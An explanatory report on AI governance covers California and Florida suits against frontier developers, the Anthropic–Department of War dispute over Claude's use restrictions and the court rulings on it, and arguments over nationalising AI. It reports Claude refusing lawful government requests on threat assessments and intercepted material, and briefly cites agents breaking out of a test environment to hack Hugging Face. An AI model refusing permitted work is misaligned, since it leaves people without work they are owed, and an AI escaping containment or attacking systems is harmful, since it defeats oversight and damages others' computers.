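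The suit relies on Section 17200 of California's Business and Professions Code, which prohibits unlawful and unfair business practices and is better known from disputes over misleading prices. Claimants can use it to enforce other laws and public policies. The nonprofits argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance, violating the state's policy that frontier AI be developed safely, and endangering other people's computers. They cite an incident in July in which hundreds of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. Athrappully notes that California law bars developers from using the defense that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

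Section 17200 suits a case like this because under it a court can order a business to change its conduct, though it can't award damages. The claimants have to show that they lost money or property, but not that a model is a product or has a defect. The nonprofits say they diverted resources from other work to deal with the threats, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023.

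The companies have strong replies. California lawmakers considered frontier AI and chose to require disclosure rather than prohibit development, so a judge may be reluctant to go further under a general business law. The order would also be hard to apply, since a model can improve at mathematics while getting worse at office work, and someone would have to decide whether it had become "more capable". The order would not bind developers outside the case, who could carry on as before.

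State governments are trying similar methods. The Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI in June under the state's law against unfair trade practices, and in September asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. An OpenAI spokesman then said the company had paused training its most capable models until they had additional safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. It isn't clear whether the lawsuit contributed to the pause.

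### Who decides under each regime

Most of these laws and proposals let a model's developer decide whether to release it, at least at first. They differ in who can reverse or penalise that decision, and on what grounds.

| | Who decides on release | Who can act later | On what grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| American liability law | Developer | Injured person, through a court | Defect or negligence |
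| EU product directive | Developer | Injured person, through a court | Defect, without proof of fault |
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Developer, after meeting the Act's requirements | Regulator | Breach of duties that depend on intended use |
| State frontier laws | Developer | State officials | Failure to publish, report or undergo an audit |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Developer | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Imminent catastrophe of a listed kind |
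| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Developer, after federal testing | Energy Department | Release without complying |
| Public Citizen suit | Court, for anything beyond current models | Court | Unlawful or unfair business practice |

Users have the least power under the rules aimed at catastrophes. The customer in the example can start a product liability case herself, and her lawyer can demand the developer's records, but she can't require an audit under the Illinois law or ask the Commerce Department's judge to suspend a model. A regulator could protect her before she was hurt, but only if it had asked how the system answers questions about insulin.

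The insurer can decide whether a nurse checks the AI's medical answers, and a court may hold it responsible if no one does. But it can't inspect the developer's training records before anything goes wrong unless its contract gives it that right, and a single insurer may lack the bargaining power to get it.

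## The seller's terms against the buyer's command: Anthropic and the US Department of War

The US Department of War, as the Department of Defense has called itself since September 2025, has far more bargaining power than an insurer. It wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow two of those uses. The department then declared the company a risk to national security. By late 2026, two federal courts had reached opposite conclusions about whether it had the power to do so.

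### From a $200 million agreement to an ultimatum

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). In March 2025 the Department of War began using Claude Gov, a group of models Anthropic makes for national security customers. The department's security agency cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting. In July 2025 the department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

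Anthropic's usage policy for military work was looser than its commercial one. It allowed offensive cyber operations, analysis of foreign intelligence and some intelligence collection. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without human involvement.

That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on the department's AI platform. Officials told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the department and its contractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two bans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then exchanged emails and draft terms for three months with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" term in every contract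 for AI services.

A military operation that month added to the department's doubts. Michael said that an Anthropic executive, talking to another supplier, had questioned the use of Claude in the operation. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic filed press articles identifying the operation as the capture of Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro. Amodei told the department that the company had no objection, and the government identified no step Anthropic had taken to stop the use.

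Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the department's other suppliers would never have a veto over it. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label that lets officials keep a supplier out of government systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because Claude would have to be both too risky for the military to use and too important for it to give up.

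### What each side wanted

The department mainly argued that the government, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces fight within the law. A commander who relies on Claude during an operation has to know that it will work. Michael also objected to how Anthropic proposed to handle exceptions, saying its leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company for permission in real time. Thayer (2026) similarly argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a supplier creates operational uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses of an essential system.

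Amodei accepted that the department makes military decisions. His objections were partly about the product, since he thought Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He also argued that AI had made forms of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address. For example, American agencies have bought location data from commercial brokers without a warrant, and a model could turn millions of these records into profiles of individuals. He repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

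Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict* reports that the department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the bans would have blocked little that the department wanted to do at the time. But the two sides also disagreed about who would decide doubtful cases. If an agency wanted Claude to analyse purchased data on a million Americans, for example, the department's term would leave government lawyers to decide whether this was lawful, while Anthropic's would let the company object that it was mass surveillance even if it was lawful.

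The scope of "all lawful uses" can also grow without a new agreement. A 2023 department directive required "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but it did not ban autonomous weapons, and the department can rewrite its own directives.

### What a military buyer normally gets

An army that buys rifles owns them, and the manufacturer has no say in where it fires them. Ownership gives an army less control over more complicated weapons. The American military owns its F-35 fighters, but contractors hold much of the technical data needed to repair them. Limits on use are also common in arms sales, although the seller imposing them is usually a state. The United States lets foreign governments use the weapons it sells them only for purposes such as self-defence and internal security.

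With custom software, the department's rights depend mostly on who paid to develop it. If the department paid for everything, it normally gets unlimited rights, which let it use, change, copy and disclose the program for any purpose. If the department and the supplier shared the cost, the department can normally do these things only for government purposes during the first five years. If the supplier paid for everything, the department gets narrower rights.

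The department, like other agencies, normally accepts the seller's standard licence for commercial software, and that licence can restrict use. Sun Microsystems long warned in its Java licence that the software was not intended for running nuclear facilities. Anthropic similarly says it bans some uses because Claude "has not been developed or is not ready" for them. Classifying Claude as commercial software therefore gives the department no automatic right to every lawful use, nor does it oblige the department to buy from Anthropic.

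A right to modify is less useful with a trained model than with ordinary software, because nobody can remove a refusal by deleting a line of code. To remove one, the department would need the weights, permission to train them further and people who could check for side effects, even if it had unlimited rights in the inference code.

Testing a model before accepting it is also harder. Suppose evaluators give a model 3,000 realistic requests and it refuses none. They can be about 95% confident that it would refuse fewer than one in 1,000 requests of the same kind. But if the chance of a refusal is $p$ and an operation involves $n$ independent requests, the chance of at least one refusal is

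$$1-(1-p)^n$$

With $p$ at 0.1% and $n$ at 1,000, this is about 63%. A model could therefore pass a demanding test and still be quite likely to refuse something during a long operation. The department had good reason to worry about this, but it would have the same problem with any supplier's model, including one sold for all lawful uses.

### A ban, a filter, a refusal and a remote switch

Anthropic could try in several ways to stop a military analyst from using Claude to combine purchased location records into profiles of everyone in Chicago. Anthropic and the Department of War sometimes failed to distinguish between these methods.

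A contractual ban does not control Claude's output, so Claude might still produce the profiles for the analyst. Anthropic could complain or end the agreement if it found out, but it probably wouldn't find out, because it cannot see the department's prompts.

The commercial version of Claude has filters, separate from the model, that can block some requests. Claude Gov had only a monitor that gave each prompt a risk score. Anthropic could not see the scores, and the monitor could not intervene.

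A learned refusal comes from the weights, so it remains when the customer runs the model on its own computers. But it enforces a ban on mass surveillance clumsily, because whether surveillance is "mass" depends on the whole programme, and the model may see only one request. Claude might refuse to summarise an intercepted threat because the text is violent, then help to build a database of innocent people because each table it is asked to make looks harmless.

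With remote access, a supplier could change a model or switch it off after delivery. Michael's four-page memorandum of March 2, the only analysis behind the designation that Judge Lin reviewed, relied heavily on this possibility. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic replied in sworn statements that it could not access a model after delivery, and that any new model would need the department's testing and approval. The government did not dispute this and later said that real-time access was not its true concern.

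### Two designations and two lawsuits

Shortly before the deadline on February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then announced that he was having the company designated a supply chain risk, and that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic", even on work unrelated to defence. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. The two had reportedly agreed on a "safety layer", which Amodei called "safety theater" in a leaked message to staff.

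On March 3 Hegseth signed formal designations under two statutes, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and 41 U.S.C. § 4713. The next day Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but they never signed a contract. On March 5 the department's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because challenges under § 4713 go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In California, Judge Lin suspended the § 3252 designation and the wider bans on March 26. The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the § 4713 designation on April 8, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). The court contrasted the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company"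 with judges managing military purchases during a conflict, as Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records.

### Judge Lin's ruling of August 27

Section 3252 dates from a 2010 law about attacks on military computer systems. It defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it. Judge Lin held that this applies to covert acts, not to a supplier's open insistence on contract terms. The government argued that Anthropic might turn to sabotage if it didn't get its way, but she found nothing to support inferring that from its stubborn bargaining.

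The government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. Its remaining argument was that it could no longer trust Anthropic. Lin replied that a supplier does not become a potential adversary by asking questions or refusing terms.

She also found procedural faults. The law required Hegseth to consider less intrusive measures, such as ending the contract in the ordinary way, but the record contained only a bare statement that none were available. The department's own rules assigned the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael did it while he was negotiating with Anthropic. He finished his memorandum one business day after Hegseth announced the result.

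Lin concluded that the government was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, in violation of the First Amendment. She pointed to Hegseth's complaint about the company's "arrogance" and Michael's about its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". She also noted that officials were discussing work with Anthropic on its Mythos model soon after calling the company a threat. Anthropic had a right to notice and a chance to respond before the government shut it out, and she found no emergency that justified skipping these steps. The government conceded that no statute authorised the ban on all business with military contractors.

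The ruling did not entitle Anthropic to military contracts. Lin wrote that the department was "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". She rejected the company's separate claim that Trump's order violated the separation of powers.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling of September 25

The D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation 2–1, in an opinion by Judge Gregory Katsas that Judge Neomi Rao joined. Congress passed § 4713 in 2018 with a broader definition of supply chain risk, according to the National Law Review's account of the decision.

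| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, malicious changes, or "otherwise subvert" | Sabotage, malicious changes, data extraction, or "otherwise manipulate" |
| Whether the court required a bad motive | Yes | No |
| Result for the department | Designation unlawful | Exclusion upheld |

The majority read "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", according to Anthropic's later petition, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. Anthropic deliberately trains Claude to refuse some tasks, so on this reading it manipulates how Claude functions. Katsas accepted that the company did so "with noble intentions", RedState reports, but thought the statute applied to what a supplier does, regardless of why. He called the manipulation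 a "certainty", not just a risk.

The majority did not say that Lin had misread § 3252, and it accepted her view that Anthropic had no bad motive. The two courts therefore agree more about the statutes than their results suggest.

The majority and Lin disagree more sharply about the government's motive. The majority found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, and noted that officials had tolerated the company's AI safety advocacy for years. Lin drew the opposite conclusion from much the same history, because the department had also accepted Anthropic's restrictions for two years and praised its work. Amodei published his refusal on February 26 and the government acted the next day, so the timing doesn't settle the matter. The officials' own words gave Lin stronger evidence, and she was also judging a much wider set of measures, including the ban on unrelated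 business.

The majority also accepted Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over a slow review of each system that used Claude. It doubted that the designation had hurt Anthropic more than an ordinary termination would have, since the company's valuation had reportedly passed $900 billion. It held that a chance to object afterwards satisfied due process and that the department had told the company promptly, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*. Anthropic (2026) said in its opening brief that it received a notice on March 4 but not the determination itself until March 19.

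### Judge Henderson's dissent and the meaning of "manipulate"

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that "otherwise manipulate" should take its meaning from the words around it. Because the phrase ends a list that includes sabotage and malicious changes, she would have limited it to subversive or deceptive acts. She warned that, on the majority's reading, a contractor whose lawful restrictions the Secretary disliked could "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". She did not believe Congress had meant the law to apply to an American company that openly builds safety limits into its product.

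The majority has a good textual argument. Congress had the 2010 definition available when it wrote the 2018 one, and it chose "any person" instead of "an adversary". Also, a soldier whose system refuses a lawful order is in the same danger whatever the supplier intended.

But if "manipulate" covers any control over how a product works, Congress had little reason to mention sabotage or malice. The definition would also cover many suppliers, such as a truck maker that fits an advertised speed limiter. The National Law Review points out that a company could become a supply chain risk because it can send out software updates or cut off customers who don't pay. The Secretary would still have to find that excluding the company was necessary for national security, but judges usually defer to such findings.

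The word "manipulate" is harder to apply to a trained model. Saying that someone manipulated a device usually implies that it would have worked differently if left alone. Claude had no earlier finished version that worked differently, because training produces both its ability to follow a commander's instructions and its tendency to refuse some of them. The majority avoided this difficulty by comparing Claude with what the buyer wanted. Associated Press' *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) quotes Katsas describing functions that the department "deems contractually authorized and necessary". By that standard, a refusal that is a safety feature for one customer could count as manipulation for another.

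### Whether Anthropic could enforce its ban through training

Lin found that the usage policy for military work was "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce. But Katsas wrote that Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", which might cause a critical defence system to "fail to engage".

These statements are easier to reconcile if they refer to different times. Once Claude is running on the department's systems, Anthropic can't see or block anything. Before delivery, Anthropic decides how to train the model and could train it to refuse what the contract forbids. Through that training, Anthropic can influence every answer the model gives, even though it has no control over the model after delivery.

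The courts also considered different questions and different evidence. Lin relied on a sworn statement from an Anthropic executive that the government did not rebut. The appeals court asked whether the department had enough support for its fear. PJ Media's *Claude's Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) reports that this support included Claude's refusal of some government requests involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material describing violence.

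Those refusals show that training can interfere with lawful government work. They are weaker evidence that Anthropic was using training to enforce its two bans, because reading intercepted messages is the kind of intelligence work its military policy allowed. PJ Media adds that Anthropic developed Claude Gov to handle more national security work. Lin describes a similar problem at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, when the commercial model refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem.

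The judges also seem to disagree about how much testing can achieve. Lin noted that the department tests each new model on the tasks it has planned, and that the government had offered no evidence that this was inadequate. At the hearing in May, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. They were right that tests can't rule out a rare refusal, but that alone doesn't justify excluding Anthropic while keeping its competitors.

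The department could investigate the training question without Anthropic's help. In a test environment, its staff could give Claude Gov tasks that the two bans forbid and similar tasks that the contract allows. If the model refused mostly the forbidden tasks, training would be enforcing the contract, as Katsas feared. If it carried out both kinds, the bans would exist only in the contract. If it refused many permitted tasks, it would be unreliable for military work, and the department would have a good reason to buy something else even if Anthropic dropped every restriction.

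### The request for a rehearing

On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider, before either the same three judges or the full court. It argued that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that presumptively covers every government contractor, and had ignored clear evidence of retaliation. It also argued that Hegseth had bypassed the law's notice requirements. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticises the panel for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words pointed to different threats.

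The government opposed the request for rehearing on November 18, saying that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). That claim is hard to accept if the majority's definition covers ordinary software updates. Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed panels that sided with the executive.

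In the meantime, the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and the work contractors do for it, but Lin's ruling protects Anthropic from the wider bans. The National Law Review says it is unclear whether a company with a military contract may use Claude in its accounting or personnel software, and predicts that some companies will drop Anthropic's products altogether to be safe.

### Who controls use and behaviour after the rulings

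Both rulings leave Anthropic free to offer Claude with restrictions and the department free to buy from someone else. Neither court rewrote the contract or ordered Anthropic to supply the model on the department's terms. The rulings differ on how much business a supplier can lose by refusing those terms. If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, a company that keeps a restriction the department dislikes may lose both the contract and its sales to other companies for their military work, even work the restriction doesn't affect.

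The D.C. Circuit decided that the government may treat a model's learned refusals as a reason to exclude its supplier. It did not decide which tasks a model should refuse, and it did not give the department a right to retrain Claude. A developer that wants military business could train a separate version with fewer refusals, as Anthropic partly did with Claude Gov, or give the department the model's weights and permission to train them. It could also give up military business and train its models as it likes.

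Neither ruling helps an insurer. Insurers can't designate a supplier a national security risk, so an insurer that wants to use a model for every lawful purpose has to negotiate for that right or choose an open-weight model with a permissive licence.

Neither court had to decide whether AGI is software. Both statutes cover information technology, a category broad enough to include routers, so nobody had to classify Claude more precisely. The cases depended on the meaning of "adversary" and "manipulate" and on what the officials had done. The judges were deciding whether Hegseth had stayed within his powers as a buyer, a much narrower question than who should govern AGI. Congress could settle part of the dispute by defining "manipulate", or by requiring suppliers to disclose before a sale which lawful tasks they have trained a model to refuse.

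## Whether a state should take control: the weapon comparison and nationalisation

In March 2026, a few days after Hegseth's announcement, Ben Thompson considered whether a government can accept private control of a technology like AGI. In *Anthropic and Alignment*, published in his technology newsletter Stratechery, he compares AI with nuclear weapons and concludes that Anthropic will have to give way, whatever the terms of its contracts.

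### Thompson's argument

Thompson begins with international law, which he calls fake because nobody can enforce it against a powerful state. The United States can bomb Iran, he observes, but not North Korea, which already has nuclear weapons. His argument about companies follows the same pattern:

1. Some capabilities, such as nuclear weapons, limit what even the strongest state is free to do.
2. AI may become one of them.
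3. A company that controls such an AI, and insists on deciding how the state may use it, has a base of power independent of the state.
4. No state will tolerate that.
5. So the company must accept a subordinate position, or the state will destroy it or remove its leader.

He concedes that the models of March 2026 were obviously not powerful enough to rival the US military. His conclusion is about the future that AI developers themselves predict.

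The fourth step is a prediction about what states will do, not a claim about what they should do. A shopkeeper who expects a gang to burn down his shop may be wise to pay, but the gang still has no right to the money. The podcast host Robert Wiblin (2026) accuses Thompson of sliding from predicting what states will do to approving of it. Thompson does also have a view about what should happen: he would rather the US government held this power than Amodei, because voters can replace a president, and he wants new laws to deal with surveillance. But that view rests on a premise about elected government, which the nuclear comparison doesn't supply. Readers disagreed about which argument he was making. The journalist Nilay Patel called the column a case for fascism, while Gruber (2026) read it as a case against rule by corporations.

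The prediction has had mixed results so far. The government did punish Anthropic, but by late 2026 the company had kept its two bans and its chief executive, and was valued at more than $900 billion. Thompson could reply that AI is not yet powerful enough to test his claim. An older case is the East India Company, which ruled much of India with an army of more than 200,000 men. Parliament began to supervise it closely in 1773 but did not take over its territories until 1858, after a rebellion. Thompson may therefore be right about how such companies end, but for 85 years the British state used supervision as a third option between submission and destruction.

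### The power to refuse

In January 2026 Amodei said that letting Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". He was objecting to arming a rival state, and taken literally the remark supports export controls on chips rather than state control of AI. Thompson's argument doesn't depend on the quotation, though, because Amodei has also predicted a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which would plainly matter in a war.

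The third step is weaker. North Korea can deter an attack because it can destroy a city. Anthropic commanded no force and could not switch off the copies of Claude it had delivered. It could only decline to supply some uses, and how much power this gave it depended on the alternatives. If the military gets a benefit $V_1$ from the best system and $V_2$ from the next best, a supplier who walks away costs it

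$$V_1 - V_2$$

which is small when several companies sell similar models. OpenAI signed its own agreement within hours.

Thompson's defenders can answer that the difference may grow. If an army organised itself around a system two years ahead of competing systems, it might have no real substitute, and the supplier's refusal could then decide whether the army could fight at all. Something like this happened with an ordinary communications service in 2022, when Elon Musk turned down a Ukrainian request to extend Starlink's satellite coverage to Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. A company can become militarily important without owning a weapon, and the usual remedy is a second supplier.

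Wiblin also asks why the government singled out one company. If officials had concluded that developers were building something like private nuclear weapons, they would have worried about OpenAI and xAI too, asked Congress for new powers and tried to stop the designs from leaking. Accepting looser contract terms does not make a developer less powerful. This is good evidence about the government's motives in February, but it doesn't refute Thompson, whose argument covers every leading developer whether or not officials acted on it. Later events fit Thompson's argument better. Ziady (2026) reports in *OpenAI in talks to give Trump administration a 5% stake* that in June the government took Anthropic's newest models offline and the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to partners it had approved.

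### The state's monopoly on force

The economist Noah Smith reaches Thompson's conclusion from a more general argument in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?* A state that a private militia can defeat can no longer make laws or keep anyone safe, so a state needs a monopoly on the use of force. That is why Americans may own guns but not nuclear bombs. Smith argues that if frontier AI becomes as powerful as a nuclear bomb, a company that demands full control of it is in effect demanding a private nuclear arsenal. If several companies had superintelligent systems that obeyed them, he argues, their chief executives would in effect be warlords. He thinks Anthropic can only submit to the state or try to overthrow it.

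Smith's own examples suggest more than two options. He says that nobody may own a tank with a working main gun, but US federal law allows it if the owner registers the gun and state law permits it. Private companies also build the military's missiles and run the government's nuclear weapons laboratories under contract. The government keeps its monopoly by controlling who may have and use these weapons, without owning every factory. Similarly, a developer could own its model but need a licence to sell it to anyone except the government.

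Smith acknowledges that the argument also assumes whoever holds a superintelligent system can make it obey. If developers can't, transferring the weights to the government won't help.

Smith's separate worry is about ordinary users, such as an angry teenager who gets round a model's safeguards and has it arrange for a laboratory to make a deadly virus. He asks why the public may use such agents without a licence. His best counterexample is cars, which people tolerate because the economy depends on them, even though a car can kill a crowd. This worry is a reason to screen users and monitor dangerous requests. Nationalising the developers would not address it, since the government would still have to decide whether teenagers could use the models.

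### Elected leaders or corporate executives

Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, makes an argument that doesn't depend on how powerful AI is. In a post that Thompson quotes, he asks whether elected leaders or corporate executives should regulate the military. Even a restriction that sounds reasonable has to be interpreted. If a supplier allows autonomous weapons only for defence, for example, someone has to decide whether parking an aircraft carrier off a hostile coast counts as defence. Luckey thinks people whom voters can remove should make those judgements.

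Luckey has identified a real problem with such terms. But his argument shows only that a supplier shouldn't have the final say over what the military does, not that the supplier must sell to it. The military can keep the final say by buying from another supplier, which Amodei offered to help it do. Wiblin points out that in undemocratic countries the state can force people to work on projects they oppose. He also cites a YouGov/Economist poll in which Americans were nearly twice as likely to support AI companies restricting military use as to say that the military should use the tools however it wants. Luckey could fairly answer that a poll is not an election, but "all lawful uses" was one department's contract term, and Congress never voted for it.

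### Ball on property and contract

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, gives the government more credit than Wiblin does. In Hyperdimensional's *Clawed*, he says it doesn't sound right for private companies to limit what the military does with technology, but he points out that thousands of them do. For example, a satellite company may forbid use in certain countries, and a fighter jet's warranty may cover only certain conditions.

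Ball distinguishes technical limits, such as "this jet is not certified above 50,000 feet", from policy limits, such as "you may not fly this jet above 50,000 feet". A technical limit describes what the maker will vouch for, while a policy limit restricts what the customer may do. Anthropic's ban on autonomous weapons was partly a technical limit, because the company thought Claude was not reliable enough. Its ban on mass surveillance was a policy limit, and Ball thinks the military probably shouldn't agree to terms like that. But two administrations did agree to them, and no law forbids such terms, partly because the distinction is hard to write into a statute.

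Ball thought the department should have cancelled the contract and added a clause to its purchasing rules barring contractors from accepting policy limits from their own suppliers. Threatening the company's other business went much further. He compared this to the military asking Google for everyone's search records and calling it a supply chain risk if it refused. Business owners would then have property in name only, since they could neither set terms nor refuse a deal. As a result, Ball expects investors to charge AI companies more for capital and foreign customers to look for alternatives.

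Thompson could accept most of this and still say that property rights give way when the stakes are high enough, as they often do. The US Constitution lets the government take private property for public use if it pays just compensation. Ball's argument is therefore strongest against improvised punishment and much weaker against a law that Congress passes openly and that compensates the owners.

### Uranium and weights

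Some people who want public ownership for other reasons also find the nuclear comparison persuasive. The economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett argued in May 2026 for nationalising parts of the AI industry, because states everywhere control nuclear technology, which can likewise power cities or destroy them. Khanna (2026), in *Who should own AI?*, replies that a state can fence a reactor and inspect an enrichment plant, while AI consists of code, models and know-how that have already spread to millions of laptops.

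This argument is convincing for models that anyone can already download. It is less convincing for future models, because training them takes an enormous number of chips in a few very large buildings, which inspectors can find. Khanna accepts that the weapon comparison applies to some extent to frontier models, but not to the thousands of firms that build applications on top of them. The data centre is the part of AI that most resembles a uranium enrichment plant. This resemblance supports controls on chips and large training runs, which a state can impose without taking over a company.

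American law also treated the two uses of nuclear technology differently. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the government a monopoly on the materials for a bomb, but from 1954 companies could own power reactors under licence. Inspectors can tell the two uses apart because reactor fuel usually contains 3 to 5% uranium-235, the fissile isotope, while a bomb needs about 90%. There is no similar measurement for a model's weights. A government that wanted to control only a model's use as a weapon would also have to control its use as an office assistant, because both uses depend on the same weights.

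AGI is also harder to keep secret than a weapon. Wiblin's *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* (December 2026) called it entirely possible that the Chinese government was already stealing weights from American companies. If so, the US government could own a model and still not control it. The state could protect the weights better than a company can, but it could do that without owning them, by setting security rules or supplying guards.

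### Whether a government would be a safer owner

Adam Thierer opposes any state ownership of AI companies. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), he calls outright ownership "hard" nationalisation and equity stakes or profit-sharing partnerships "soft" nationalisation. He thinks both assume that AI is too important to leave to competition. He sees markets as a way to discover which ideas work, and thinks officials who owned AI companies would have to guess which firms and designs deserved support. He would instead address AI's risks through generally applicable regulations and broad-based taxes.

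Thierer's history is selective, since the US military built the GPS satellites and private companies have created many products that depend on them. His argument also carries less weight with people who fear a catastrophe. Khanna expects nationalised laboratories to be slower and perhaps safer, and someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast would count the slowness as a benefit. Thierer's argument also assumes that mistakes in AI will usually be small enough to learn from. His point about officials choosing winners is stronger, because it applies even to a careful government.

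A different worry is that the government would gain too much power. Thompson himself writes that if all AI systems were closed, their owners would have unimaginable power, which is partly why he favours open models. A government that nationalised every leading developer would be such an owner. It would also need the cooperation of fewer people than governments do now, as the insurer would if it replaced its clerks.

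The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel develops this worry in an essay from March 2026. Dwarkesh Podcast's *I'm glad the Anthropic fight is happening now* (2026) gives his estimate that processing the pictures from every CCTV camera in the United States could cost $30 billion today. One can get roughly this figure by assuming 100 million cameras, one picture from each every ten seconds (about 3.15 million a year), 1,000 tokens a picture and a price of ten cents per million tokens:

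$$10^{8} \times 3.15 \times 10^{6} \times 10^{3} \times \frac{\$0.10}{10^{6}} \approx \$32 \text{ billion a year}$$

If the price fell by 90% each year, the bill would be about $32 million after three years, which a large city could pay. Cost has so far protected people from surveillance that the law allows, and that protection is disappearing regardless of who owns the models. According to *The most important question nobody's asking about AI* (2026), a summary of the essay, Patel ranks mass surveillance only tenth among the frightening things a government could do with control of AI.

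Patel mainly asks whom an AI should obey: the company that made it, the person using it, the government or its own values. Each option has a danger. A model that always obeys its maker makes the maker powerful, one that always obeys its user will help criminals, and one that always obeys the government will help a bad government. A model that follows its own values may be impossible to correct if training gave it the wrong ones. Patel rejects both purely private and purely state control. He puts his hope in competition between several centres of power and in political norms like the taboo on using nuclear weapons, which has held since 1945.

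The nuclear taboo is an encouraging example but not a close parallel. Everyone can see a nuclear explosion, and the victim or its allies may be able to retaliate. Citizens may never find out that their government is using AI to track them, and they can't retaliate in kind. A norm against such tracking would therefore need courts, auditors or whistleblowers who could discover violations. Defenders of state control can also argue that a government at least has elections and judges, whereas a company's customers cannot vote out its founders. Ball answers that control by the government is different from control by the people, and that the gap between them is growing.

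### Regulation and compulsory orders

TBPN Digest's *Dean Ball* (2026) reports that Ball wants AI regulated, preferably through something like bank supervision, which applies to companies rather than to each product. A bank's supervisors look at its reserves and management but don't approve every loan. AI supervisors might check a developer's security and testing but let it choose which models to sell. Such regulation gives the state influence over access, use and behaviour, while the company keeps its property and makes most decisions.

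New laws will be hard to pass. Wiblin puts the Democrats at 56 senators and at least 250 House members after the November 2026 elections. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so a law that President Trump opposed would need support from at least 11 Republican senators and up to 40 House Republicans.

An official can issue a compulsory order under existing law. The Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War, lets the president require companies to fill defence orders before others. Hegseth threatened to use it to obtain Claude without restrictions. It isn't clear that he could have, because the regulations let a company reject an order for something it doesn't supply, which might include a retrained version of Claude. According to TBPN Digest, Ball would use the act to give the government priority on computing power in an emergency,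 which is much closer to the act's original purpose.

The order that took Fable and Mythos offline in June gave the state control of access without giving it any shares. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order relied on a power to control emerging technologies and on a rule about foreign military intelligence.

### Public shareholdings

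Kalash thinks most democratic governments are unlikely to seize AI companies, and that nationalisation usually begins with shareholdings, subsidies and purchasing. By that standard, nationalisation is well under way in the United States. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* cites the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, for the figure of 41 and reports that Trump has considered adding a stake in Nvidia. Cato Institute's *President Trump's Equity Deals and the Senate Defense Bill* adds that 22 of the 41 deals had only been announced.

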